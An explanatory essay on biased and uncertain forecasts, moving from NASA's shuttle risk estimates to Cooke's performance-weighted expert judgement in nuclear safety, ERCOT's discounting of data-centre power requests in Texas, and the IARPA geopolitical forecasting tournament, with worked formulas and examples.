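NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011. The second was Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

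The average does not show how much the risk changed over time. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied NASA's most recent risk model to the shuttle as it was at earlier dates. The estimated risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after the accidents had revealed its main sources. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. A news account quoted by collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight.

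If these estimates are right, the engineers' 1 in 100 was about ten times too low and the managers' figure about 10,000 times too low. The estimates may be too high, since the analysts knew about both accidents, and at a risk of 1 in 10 per flight the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is only 8%. But Orr (2015) cites NASA's retrospective estimate of a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would kill the crew during the first ascent. Software was one of the best-run parts of the programme, and even its risk was higher than the managers' figure for the whole vehicle.

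A formal analysis before Challenger's last flight would have helped, though it would still have been too optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the risk was about five times what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment would have found, which implies that the assessment would have put it at about 1 in 50. Later estimates also changed with events. One assessment after Challenger put the risk at 1 in 78, and by 1998 another had put it at 1 in 234. After Columbia, a rough official estimate was about 1 in 100, according to The New York Times (2005).

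### Why the low figure lasted

Feynman suggested that managers might have exaggerated to keep government money coming, or might have sincerely believed their figure. The best evidence for deliberate distortion is the first plutonium study. The Air Force's reviewers noted that the study gathered data on booster failures, then disregarded them and assigned lower risks, apparently at the sponsor's direction, so somebody knew about the higher figures. But managers who privately believed the risk was 1 in 100 would have expected a disaster within a few years at the flight rates they were promising, and a disaster would have lost NASA far more support than a sober estimate would have.

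Feynman later theorised that the managers were engaged in motivated reasoning. He thought senior managers knew they had oversold the shuttle and did not want to hear about the engineers' difficulties, because ignorance let them be more "honest" with Congress. This theory fits their reluctance to commission risk studies and would explain how they could sincerely believe their estimates despite so much contrary evidence. Feynman admitted that many people had told him it was wrong.

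The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account of the decision to launch. According to Jones, she concluded that managers had made mistakes rather than broken rules. She called what happened the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has followed. The seals were never supposed to erode, but when they did, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and further erosion then counted as expected. When hot gas eroded one ring to a third of the depth at which a test ring had failed, officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load has no safety factor.

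Feynman compared such flights to Russian roulette, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the comparison could be made only in hindsight, because people at NASA did not think they were risking a disaster. The Board found that engineers and managers had accepted foam strikes on Columbia by the same steps 17 years later, which counts against blaming a few dishonest managers.

Normalisation explains the decision to keep flying better than it explains the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA took that figure from a design goal, and engineers who sat through the same reviews still gave much higher risks. Managers most likely treated the goal as an estimate and had strong reasons not to check it, which is incentive bias even if nobody lied.

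### How far one case can be generalised

Challenger shows that an organisation can defend a figure that is wrong by a factor of thousands while some of its own engineers know better. It doesn't show how common this is, because governments set up commissions after accidents, and nobody investigates a project with an equally baseless figure that happens to fly safely. NASA's managers and engineers also had different information as well as different stakes, since engineers saw the cracked turbine blades and managers often saw only summaries.

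A comparison within NASA offers some evidence that a stake in the programme was not enough by itself to corrupt safety judgements. The shuttle's computer software came from the same agency under the same budget, yet Feynman found no decline in its standards. A separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, treated any error as serious, and had found only about six. However, managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests too.

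Other technologies suggest how much error to expect without unusual pressure. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that total risk early in a programme was about 3 times the known risk for the Atlas rocket and 10 times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets. For nuclear reactors, they estimate that total risk was 4 to 10 times the risk predicted by the first full assessment. The engineers' error, a factor of about ten, is at the top of this range. The managers' error was a thousand times larger than the engineers', too large to attribute to the usual difficulty of foreseeing how a new machine will fail.

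## Nuclear safety: weighting experts by their answers to test questions

A probabilistic risk assessment needs failure rates for pumps, valves and pipes, and experts have to estimate them where records are too thin. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US government, documented how it obtained such estimates. The documentation showed how far apart the experts' estimates were, but not how to choose between them or combine them.

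Regulators faced the same problem with two computer codes that estimate the harm a reactor accident would do, MACCS in the United States and COSYMA in Europe. The developers of earlier codes had supplied most of the uncertainty ranges themselves. Harper's *Probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission began a joint study in 1991 to obtain better ranges. The study questioned panels of specialists from many institutions and weighted them using the "classical model" of Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology. The model is a form of structured expert judgement, a documented procedure for eliciting and combining experts' numbers.

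### Questioning the experts

*Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) sets out the procedure. The organisers ask known specialists to name others, then ask the people named to do the same, until few new names appear. They pick about eight experts who have different employers and draw on different kinds of evidence. In the joint study, the experts typically trained together for two days, and each then answered in a separate interview and explained their reasoning in writing.

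For each question, an expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 5% chance of being above the third. The quantiles therefore divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

Some of the questions are test questions (also called seed questions), whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. A panel usually gets 10 to 30. Unpublished experiments are a good source of test questions, which should come from the experts' own field. In one experiment, teachers at a technical institute did better than their students on technical questions but not on general knowledge, so a general quiz would not have identified the better engineers.

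### From answers to weights

The calibration score compares the expert's probabilities with where the true answers fell. If there are N test questions, pₖ is the probability of interval k, and sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in it, the score is

C = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)),

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The sum is zero when the shares match the probabilities and grows as they move apart. C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so higher is better and 1 is the maximum.

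With 20 test questions, a calibrated expert should expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four intervals. Those exact counts give a sum of zero and a score of 1. Counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 mean shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the sum is

2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751.

Multiplying by 40 gives 30.0, and C is about 0.0000014. This expert is badly overconfident, because 12 of the 20 correct answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only two should have.

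| True answers in each interval | Outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.00014 |
| 6, 4, 4, 6 | 12 | 0.0000014 |

An expert whose ranges were so wide that the answers fell 0, 10, 10, 0 would still score 0.24, so analysts also compute an information score, which rewards narrow ranges:

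I = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/rᵢₖ).

Here rᵢₖ is the share of the plausible range for question i that interval k takes up. The plausible range covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15 for that question, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 gets 1.76.

An expert's weight is then

w ∝ C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 if C < α,

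and the combined forecast is the linear pool of the experts' distributions with these weights. To set the cut-off α, the analyst tries each possible value, scores the resulting pool on the test questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the pool the highest C × I.

The calibration score affects the product far more than the information score does. Cooke and Goossens say that within a panel of five experts, calibration scores typically vary by a factor of 10,000 and information scores seldom by a factor of more than three. If there were no cut-off and the expert with counts of 6, 4, 4, 6 were three times as informative as the one with 1, 9, 9, 1, the first expert's weight would still be only about four millionths of the second's. The cut-off also makes the weight a proper score over a long run of questions.

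### What the nuclear panels showed

Most of the experts were poorly calibrated. Only six of the 47 individual calibration scores that Cooke and Goossens list were above 0.05. Later panels did little better. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

The combined forecasts did better than most individual experts. The table gives their calibration scores, which can be compared only within a row because the number of test questions differs between rows.

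| Subject | Test questions | Performance weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the plume | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Dry deposition | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Wet deposition | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Transfer to animals | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Soil and plants | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Doses inside the body | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Early health effects | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

On the plume panel, the cut-off was 0.02, and only three of the eight experts kept any weight. Their calibration scores were 0.13, 0.03 and 0.02. Multiplying these by their information scores gives 0.161, 0.049 and 0.026, which would put their weights at 68%, 21% and 11%. The study's weights also varied by question, depending on how narrow each expert's ranges were. For dry deposition and for animals, a single expert received all the weight.

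Each of the seven experts on early health effects scored 0.0001, but even their equally weighted pool scored 0.07. Averaging distributions with different centres produces a wider distribution, which offsets some of the overconfidence. Averaging did not help the soil and plant panel, and Cooke and Goossens concluded that the test questions had not established confidence in that panel's results. Its four experts sometimes gave ranges that barely overlapped for quantities that others had already measured, even though nobody had an obvious reason to bias those answers.

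The panel on late health effects had no usable test questions, because the answers depended on data about Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors that were not due until 2001. With its experts weighted equally, the panel estimated that a large, rapid dose of radiation adds 10.2 percentage points to lifetime cancer risk per gray (a unit of absorbed dose), with a 90% range of 3.5 to 28.5. Four existing estimates, three from scientific bodies and one from COSYMA, ranged only from 5.0 to 12.1. If the panel was right, the spread between organisations greatly understated the uncertainty.

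### Do performance weights predict better?

In the table of panels, the same questions are used to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* raises this objection to an early evaluation and adds that C × I was both the weighting formula and the measure of success.

Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* and made the data available, which allowed other researchers to test the method. Colson and Cooke (2017) describe the results in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better on 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage on 28 panels,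 but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert had put the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, so they did equally well and their pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse if the analyst removes a head, so the pool always gives the removed result 32% instead of 50%. The bias is real, but the example also shows how much a weight can depend on one answer. In actual panels, removing a question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

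Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the test questions, scored the pool on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. On 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, performance weights won in 32 when the same questions were used to set the weights and score the pool, and in 26 under cross-validation. If the methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be 0.001. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 panels, and performance weights won in 42.

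Performance weights had the advantage because they produced narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. Performance weights therefore made the forecasts much more informative but slightly less well calibrated. A reader who mainly worries about being surprised by an extreme outcome might reasonably prefer equal weights.

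Cross-validation does not answer the objection that C × I is the method's own measure, but forecasts can also be judged by the distance between their median and the truth. Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as far as that of the equally weighted pool. The ratio of these figures implies that performance weights reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights, and the same questions were used to set the weights and test them. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts for ranges and averaging whole distributions. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, the average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to the true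 figure of 200.

Performance weights can help only if some experts really are better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. Differences between experts were almost never as large in the shuffled panels as in the real ones, so luck cannot explain the real differences. Weighting also helped most where one expert stood out. On panels where one expert received all the weight, the pool's C × I under cross-validation was on average 2.0 times that of equal weights, compared with 1.4 times on other panels.

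Critics have also proposed scoring each answer separately, for example with the Brier score. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, object that this can reward poor calibration. They imagine two forecasters who use the same probabilities equally often over 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days given probabilities between 5% and 45%, and on 99% of those given 55% to 95%. The second has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17, but also separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, and a reader who knew the record could correct the probabilities. The example shows that the two scores reward different things more than it shows that the Brier score is wrong.

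Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the large evaluations, so he has a stake in their results. The data are public, which reduces this problem because sceptics can rerun the tests.

### When test questions are related

The calibration formula treats the test questions as independent, but they often are not, because one unexpected event can make an expert wrong on several at once.

Nane and Cooke's analysis of an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 test questions suggests how strong such shared errors can be. They recorded where each true answer fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. This means that the experts tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. They were not necessarily equally good, since an overconfident expert who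 misses equally often on both sides has the same average position as a calibrated one.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) is the newest work on this problem. In simulations with related questions, the usual formula rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. The simplest correction replaces N with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 test questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates depend on how the questions are assumed to be related.

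If the 20 related questions in the worked example counted as only 12 independent questions, the score of the expert with counts of 2, 8, 8, 2 would rise from 0.62 to 0.79, and that of the expert with 3, 7, 7, 3 from 0.10 to 0.30. If the two experts had equal information scores, the first expert's weight would fall from about six times the second's to less than three times. The expert with 6, 4, 4, 6 would still score only 0.0004. Related questions therefore matter most when dividing weight among reasonably good experts. When Calleo applied corrections of plausible size to 45 published studies, more than 5% of the weight shifted between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies.

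Researchers have also tried the method on language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that simple averages were competitive with Cooke's weights when every model in a group was strong. The weights had a clearer advantage when the group included unreliable models.

### The answer in which an employer has a stake

Cooke and Goossens note that experts have "jobs, mortgages and professional reputations", and that under equal weights an industry that funds more institutes may have more influence on the pooled estimate. Weighting experts by performance removes that advantage. The guide also recommends publishing the experts' names separately from their answers, while letting peer reviewers see both. A toxicologist at a drug company can then disagree with the company without embarrassing it in public. This protects experts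 who want to be honest, but it doesn't address those who share their employer's aims.

Test questions reveal shading only if the expert shades those answers too. Suppose a calibrated expert with bell-shaped distributions lowers every quantile by one standard deviation. The numbers of true answers in the four ranges set by the quantiles, from lowest to highest, would typically be 0, 3, 12 and 5, giving a calibration score of about 0.0009. If the same expert answers the test questions honestly and lowers only the estimate that matters to the employer, the expected counts remain 1, 9, 9 and 1. Even if the analyst hides which questions are tests, an engineer at a pipe manufacturer would know which answer could hurt pipe sales.

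Performance weights can increase the effect of this kind of shading. Suppose two experts are equally informative, but one has a calibration score of 1 and the other 0.62. The first gets 62% of the weight. If that expert lowers an estimate by 10 units, the pooled mean falls by 6.2 units, compared with 5 under equal weights. On the dry deposition panel, where one expert had all the weight, the same change would have lowered it by 10. Performance weights improve accuracy most when a single expert dominates, which is also when that expert's interests can most affect the result.

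A proper score offers no protection here, because an expert who wants to influence a decision has an incentive to answer the test questions honestly, earn weight, and then use that weight to influence the decision. The validation studies provide little evidence of how often this happens. Colson and Cooke checked whether the number of experts, the number of test questions or the interview style predicted a panel's success, but they did not look at who employed the experts.

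A better defence is to choose test questions in which the employer has the same stake. A pipe manufacturer's engineer could predict next year's failures of the company's own pipes, so that too low an estimate would reduce the engineer's weight once the failures were counted. Cooke and Goossens rate predictions in the expert's own field as the most meaningful test questions and the hardest to produce. Such questions are especially scarce for the consequences of a severe reactor accident, and the answer to the real question may never be known. Reviewers then have to rely on the experts' written reasoning, which they can at least check against the data it cites.

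## Electricity for data centres in Texas: discounting requests from interested parties

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, learns every year which of the data centres planned for that year have started drawing power. It can therefore check developers' requests against the power they later use. In April 2026, ERCOT filed a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 367,790 megawatts (MW) in 2032 (ERCOT, 2026). The record at the time was 85,508 MW, set in August 2023. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, warned when he released the forecast that he thought it was too high.

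### How the forecast came to be so high

ERCOT's own base forecast rises only from 98,087 MW in 2026 to 111,318 MW in 2032, according to Sinha (2026), in *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth*. It covers economic growth, electric vehicles, rooftop solar and the large users already on the grid. The other 256,472 MW, about 70% of the total, consists of new projects that utilities reported to ERCOT. Data centres make up more than 235,000 MW of the 2032 figure, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*

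ERCOT had to file the 367,790 MW forecast because of Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, as KRGV's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand* explains. ERCOT can ask its regulator, the Public Utility Commission, for permission to adjust the forecast, but the rule, as quoted by Texas Scorecard, requires evidence such as "actual historical realization rates". The forecast is therefore more like CBO's current-law baseline than a best guess.

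The forecast was already implausible for its first year. It put peak demand in 2026 at 112,000 MW, while ERCOT separately expected between 90,500 and 98,000 MW that summer, according to Utility Dive. The growth rate was also implausible, because adding 256,472 MW in six years means connecting about 43,000 MW a year. ERCOT expected large users to add nearly 2,000 MW between May and September 2026, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT predicts record summer energy demand* (2026). At that pace, they would add less than 5,000 MW a year.

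ERCOT uses the forecast to plan power lines and to judge whether Texas will have enough power plants, and calls it one of the more consequential numbers in its planning (ERCOT, 2026). If the forecast is too high, customers may pay for lines that nobody needs.

### Who gains from a large request

A developer who wants to build one data centre can request power in several places and build wherever the connection comes first. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many of the requests as "phantom" demand from big cloud companies comparing sites. Suppose a developer is certain to build one data centre and requests 500 MW from each of three utilities. Each utility can honestly report a serious customer, but together they report 1,500 MW for one data centre. Developers also have a reason to request more power than they need at first, to leave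 room to expand.

ERCOT would learn more from requests if they cost more to make. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, objected in its *PGRR Comments* (2026) to the financial commitments that ERCOT proposed to require, arguing that they were unfair to developers who had already committed large sums under the earlier rules. Crusoe has an obvious interest in lower requirements, but its argument has some merit, since a new deposit adds little evidence that a company intends to build if it has already spent heavily on a site.

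The utilities that pass these requests on also gain from high demand, because it supports a larger investment plan and they earn a regulated return on what they invest. The Texas utility Oncor planned to invest $47.5 billion between 2026 and 2030, and in November 2026 its majority owner expected the next five-year plan to be 20% larger, according to T&D World's *Oncor Executives Prep for 20% Pop in Spending Plans*.

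State officials want the investment that data centres bring. They also remember the winter of 2021, when the grid failed and millions of Texans lost power, so they have reason to prefer too much capacity to too little. But residents, whose votes they need, worry about electricity bills and water. ERCOT has no commercial stake in data centres, but it would take much of the blame for a blackout, which gives it a reason to forecast too much demand rather than too little. Its warning that the forecast was too high is more credible because it goes against that incentive.

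### Discounting requests by past performance

The realisation rate is the share of a requested quantity that in fact materialises:

r = MW that materialised / MW requested

adjusted forecast = base forecast + r × MW requested

This applies the regression correction for finance ministries, with the intercept fixed at zero, only to the new projects. Suppose utilities had told ERCOT to expect 5,000 MW of new data centres by a certain date, and 1,500 MW had connected by then. The realisation rate would be 30%, and the adjusted forecast for 2032 would be 111,318 + 0.3 × 256,472, or about 188,300 MW. At 10% it would be about 137,000 MW, and at 50% about 239,600 MW. An error of ten percentage points in the rate would therefore change the forecast by almost a third of the 2023 record.

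ERCOT had already discounted requests a year earlier. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) makes three adjustments:

1. It delays every project by 180 days, the average delay among projects due between 2022 and 2024. A data centre due on 1 March 2027 would count only from 28 August, after most of the summer.
2. It reduces data centres, other than cryptocurrency mines, to 49.8% of the power requested, because that was the average peak use at recent sites.
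3. It reduces projects without a signed contract to 55.4%. For these, an officer of the utility had vouched in a letter that the project was viable, and 55.4% of such projects due in 2024 had connected.

The last two adjustments multiply, so a data centre with only an officer's letter counts for 0.498 × 0.554, or 27.6%, of its request. The table applies them to an invented set of requests.

| Type of project | Requested (MW) | Share counted | Counted (MW) |
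|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre with contract | 4,000 | 49.8% | 1,992 |
| Data centre with officer's letter | 4,000 | 27.6% | 1,104 |
| Factory with contract | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Factory with officer's letter | 1,000 | 55.4% | 554 |
| Total | 10,000 | 46.5% | 4,650 |

With these adjustments, ERCOT forecast a peak of 144,522 MW in 2031. Its forecasts for the early years look reasonable, but they hardly test the discounts because those years include few of the disputed projects. ERCOT forecast 85,759 MW for 2025, and the actual peak must have been lower because the 2023 record still stood in April 2026. It forecast 94,650 MW for 2026, which is in the middle of the range it later expected.

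The data behind the discounts were thin. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) lists data centres approved for 2,805 MW that had together peaked at 1,397 MW, or 49.8%. Some were presumably still installing computers and would eventually use more. The 55.4% is a share of projects rather than of megawatts, and the two can differ widely. If nine projects of 100 MW and one of 1,100 MW are due, and only eight of the small ones connect, the rate is 80% by number but 40% by megawatts.

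At a meeting in June 2025, one of the state's commissioners told ERCOT "I want to see your work", S&P Global reported.

### The regulator's choice and the August pause

In May 2026, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to reduce the new forecast. The first was a historical realisation rate. ERCOT would take the data centres and cryptocurrency mines that utilities had reported in 2025 as due to connect by 1 March 2026, and calculate how many had connected. The second was to count only projects that met the entry requirements for "Batch Zero", a new joint study of projects of 75 MW or more.

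ERCOT previously studied large projects one at a time, in a system built for 40 to 50 of them. It then received 225 new requests, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. Batch Zero sorts projects into three groups. Base load is mature enough to receive all the power it asked for, studied load may receive only part, and excluded load has to wait for a later batch.

ERCOT preferred the second method, and on 18 June the commission agreed to use the base-load figure. According to ERCOT (2026), the commissioners reasoned that the Batch Zero rules had been through extensive public comment and would tie planning to actual numbers. The commission also let ERCOT skip two regular planning reports that year, partly because the adjusted forecast would not be ready in time.

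Another advantage of Batch Zero is that ERCOT can check much of what developers tell it. Depending on how far along a project is, its developer may have to show control of the site and declare that it has ordered equipment and signed binding contracts with builders. Developers also have to disclose substantially similar requests, which should expose some of the duplicates. ERCOT can remove a project if a declaration was materially false, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. These disclosures are closer to the verifiable claims that Milgrom and Roberts studied than to cheap talk.

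A forecast from base load alone can still be too high or too low. It will be too high if ERCOT counts each project at its full allocation but data centres use only half of what they request. It will be too low if many studied or excluded projects connect by 2032. ERCOT planned to add scenarios with studied load to its reliability assessment, according to *Supply Analysis Working Group (SAWG) July 2026 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026).

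On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the grid. ERCOT stopped the Batch Zero study and stopped approving connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. It scheduled its verification report for 10 December and a commission meeting for 17 December, and postponed the adjusted forecast until it had made the final classifications (ERCOT, 2026).

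The latest full forecast adjusted for realisation is therefore still that of April 2025, which puts the peak at 144,522 MW in 2031. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) gives ERCOT's long-term forecast as 154,000 MW by 2035. *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026) describes faster growth, but energy use can double without the peak doubling. In the 2025 forecast, annual energy use more than doubles by 2031 while the peak rises by 69%, because data centres run day and night.

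In a preliminary count of Batch Zero released in September, ERCOT had accepted 362 projects requesting 191,800 MW and excluded 373 requesting more than 300,000 MW, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). The 191,800 MW includes studied load and was subject to disputes, so it is not a forecast. Still, in June ERCOT had expected only a little over 100,000 MW to qualify. Either many more projects were mature than ERCOT thought, or the requirements were easier to meet on paper.

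### When a past realisation rate misleads

New rules can make an old completion rate too low. Suppose developers used to build 30 of every 100 MW they requested. New deposits then deter requests for 50 of the 70 MW that nobody was going to build. Developers still build 30 MW, but out of 50 MW requested, so the true rate is 60%. A planner who applies the old 30% rate will forecast 15 MW, half of what gets built.

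The mix of applicants can also change. If established companies build 80% of what they request and speculators build 10%, then 45% of the requested capacity gets built when each group accounts for half of it. When speculators account for four-fifths, the rate falls to 24%, even though neither group has changed its behaviour. The 2025 discount for data centres was based on sites totalling 2,805 MW, and the requests in the 2026 forecast are more than 80 times as large. Many of the new applicants are also relying on the same AI companies' forecasts of progress, so if those are wrong, a large share of the projects could fail together.

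A project may also miss its date for reasons that have little to do with the applicant. When the pause began, 17 large data centres and cryptocurrency mines, with a planned peak of 6,608 MW, needed only ERCOT's approval to start. Any still waiting at the end of 2026 would count as failures in a realisation rate measured then. Power supply may be a longer-lasting obstacle. The consultancy Ascend Analytics estimates that more than 80% of new large users seeking a connection will have no matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). Some developers may build their own power plants instead. They have another reason to do so because the pause did not apply to data centres that need no grid connection (Houston Public Media, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*). Their requests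 to ERCOT would then not lead to grid connections, even though they built the data centres.

The discount can also change the requests. Suppose ERCOT plans lines for half of what applicants request. A developer that needs 500 MW and expects the discount can ask for 1,000 MW. It later uses 500, so the measured rate of use is 50% and the discount appears correct. A developer that honestly asked for 500 would count for only 250, so honest applicants learn to inflate their requests too. If some ask for even more to be safe, the measured rate falls, ERCOT increases the discount, and requests grow again. A deposit for each megawatt limits this growth if developers forfeit the deposit on power they don't use.

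### Making the parts add up to the total

A planner needs local forecasts as well as a statewide one, because spare power lines in west Texas do not help Houston. ERCOT's 2025 forecast for the state is the sum of its forecasts for eight weather zones, so any local bias carries into the total. A planner could instead make a separate statewide forecast, perhaps from the number of power plants and computer chips that manufacturers can deliver, though it will seldom match the sum of the local forecasts.

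Hierarchical reconciliation adjusts forecasts of a total and its parts so that the parts add up to the total. The statistician Rob Hyndman and colleagues proposed a general regression method for this in 2011. In 2019 Shanika Wickramasuriya, George Athanasopoulos and Hyndman published the minimum-trace method, which accounts for each forecast's accuracy. It minimises the sum of the adjusted forecasts' error variances (the trace of the errors' covariance matrix).

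The calculation is short for one total and its parts if their errors are independent. Let d be the sum of the parts minus the forecast total, v₀ the error variance of the total, vᵢ that of part i, and V the sum of all these variances. Then

adjusted total = total + d × v₀/V

adjusted part i = part i − d × vᵢ/V.

Suppose the statewide forecast is 100 and two utilities forecast 80 and 60 for their own areas. The parts add up to 140, so the gap, d, is 40. If all three forecasts have the same error variance, each moves by a third of the gap, or 13.3. The total rises to 113.3 and the parts fall to 66.7 and 46.7. If each part has nine times the error variance of the total, the total moves by only 1/19 of the gap and each part moves by 9/19, which gives about 102.1, 61.1 and 41.1.

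For larger hierarchies with related errors, the general formula is

ỹ = S(SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹ŷ,

where ŷ lists the original forecasts and ỹ the adjusted ones, S is a matrix of zeros and ones that adds the parts up into totals, and W is the covariance matrix of the original errors.

The method assumes that the original forecasts are unbiased. Suppose both utilities in the example inflated their forecasts and the true values are 50 and 50. The statewide forecast of 100 was then correct, and reconciliation with equal variances raises it to 113.3. Giving the utilities a larger variance reduces this error. But if a utility always overstated demand by exactly 30, its forecast errors would have zero variance, so reconciliation would leave its forecast unchanged.

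Inflated forecasts can also harm other utilities. If the forecasts have equal variances, a utility that adds 30 to its forecast raises its own adjusted figure by 20 and the total by 10, and lowers the other utility's figure by 10. If ERCOT allocated new lines according to the adjusted figures, an honest utility would lose capacity to one that exaggerated.

ERCOT would therefore have to correct the requests before reconciling them. If past realisation rates were 60% for the first utility and 80% for the second, their forecasts of 80 and 60 both become 48. The parts now add up to 96. Reconciliation with equal variances then gives a total of 98.7 and 49.3 for each part, all close to the truth.

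This order of work still fails for the developer who requested 500 MW from each of three utilities. Applying a realisation rate of one-third gives each utility 167 MW and the state 500 MW. The utilities' figures already add up to the correct total, so reconciliation doesn't change them. But one utility will need lines for 500 MW and the other two will need none. ERCOT can find out which one only by identifying the duplicate requests and learning where the developer intends to build.

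## A geopolitical forecasting tournament: combining many forecasters with no stake in the outcome

Almost everyone who supplies ERCOT with numbers stands to gain or lose from the forecast. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded an experiment in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events abroad. Most of these volunteers could neither influence the events nor profit from them. There was little incentive bias to correct, so the main problem was to find the good forecasters and combine what they knew.

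### The tournament and its results

Five research teams competed to answer about 500 questions that IARPA set over four years. Each team had to submit a probability for every open question every day. Most deadlines were between a month and a year away. Many were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 by a certain date. Others had several possible answers, and some were conditional (how likely one event was if another happened).

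Each forecaster's score on a question was the Brier score averaged over the days the question was open. Suppose an event happens after 100 days, and a forecaster gave it 60% for the first 60 days and 90% for the other 40. On the scale from 0 to 1, the daily scores are 0.16 and 0.01, and the average is 0.10. Someone who moved from 60% to 90% after only ten days would get a better, lower score of 0.025, so the rule rewards forecasters for being right early.

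The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, won easily. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that it beat a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Tetlock had an interest in that result, but IARPA, the sponsor, set the questions.

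The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions so it could measure what improved accuracy. About an hour of training in probability, including how to start from the past frequency of similar events, made forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. Chang and colleagues (2016) later estimated the gain at between 6% and 11% over the four years. Tetlock and Gardner report that in the first year, volunteers who worked in online teams were 23% more accurate than those who worked alone.

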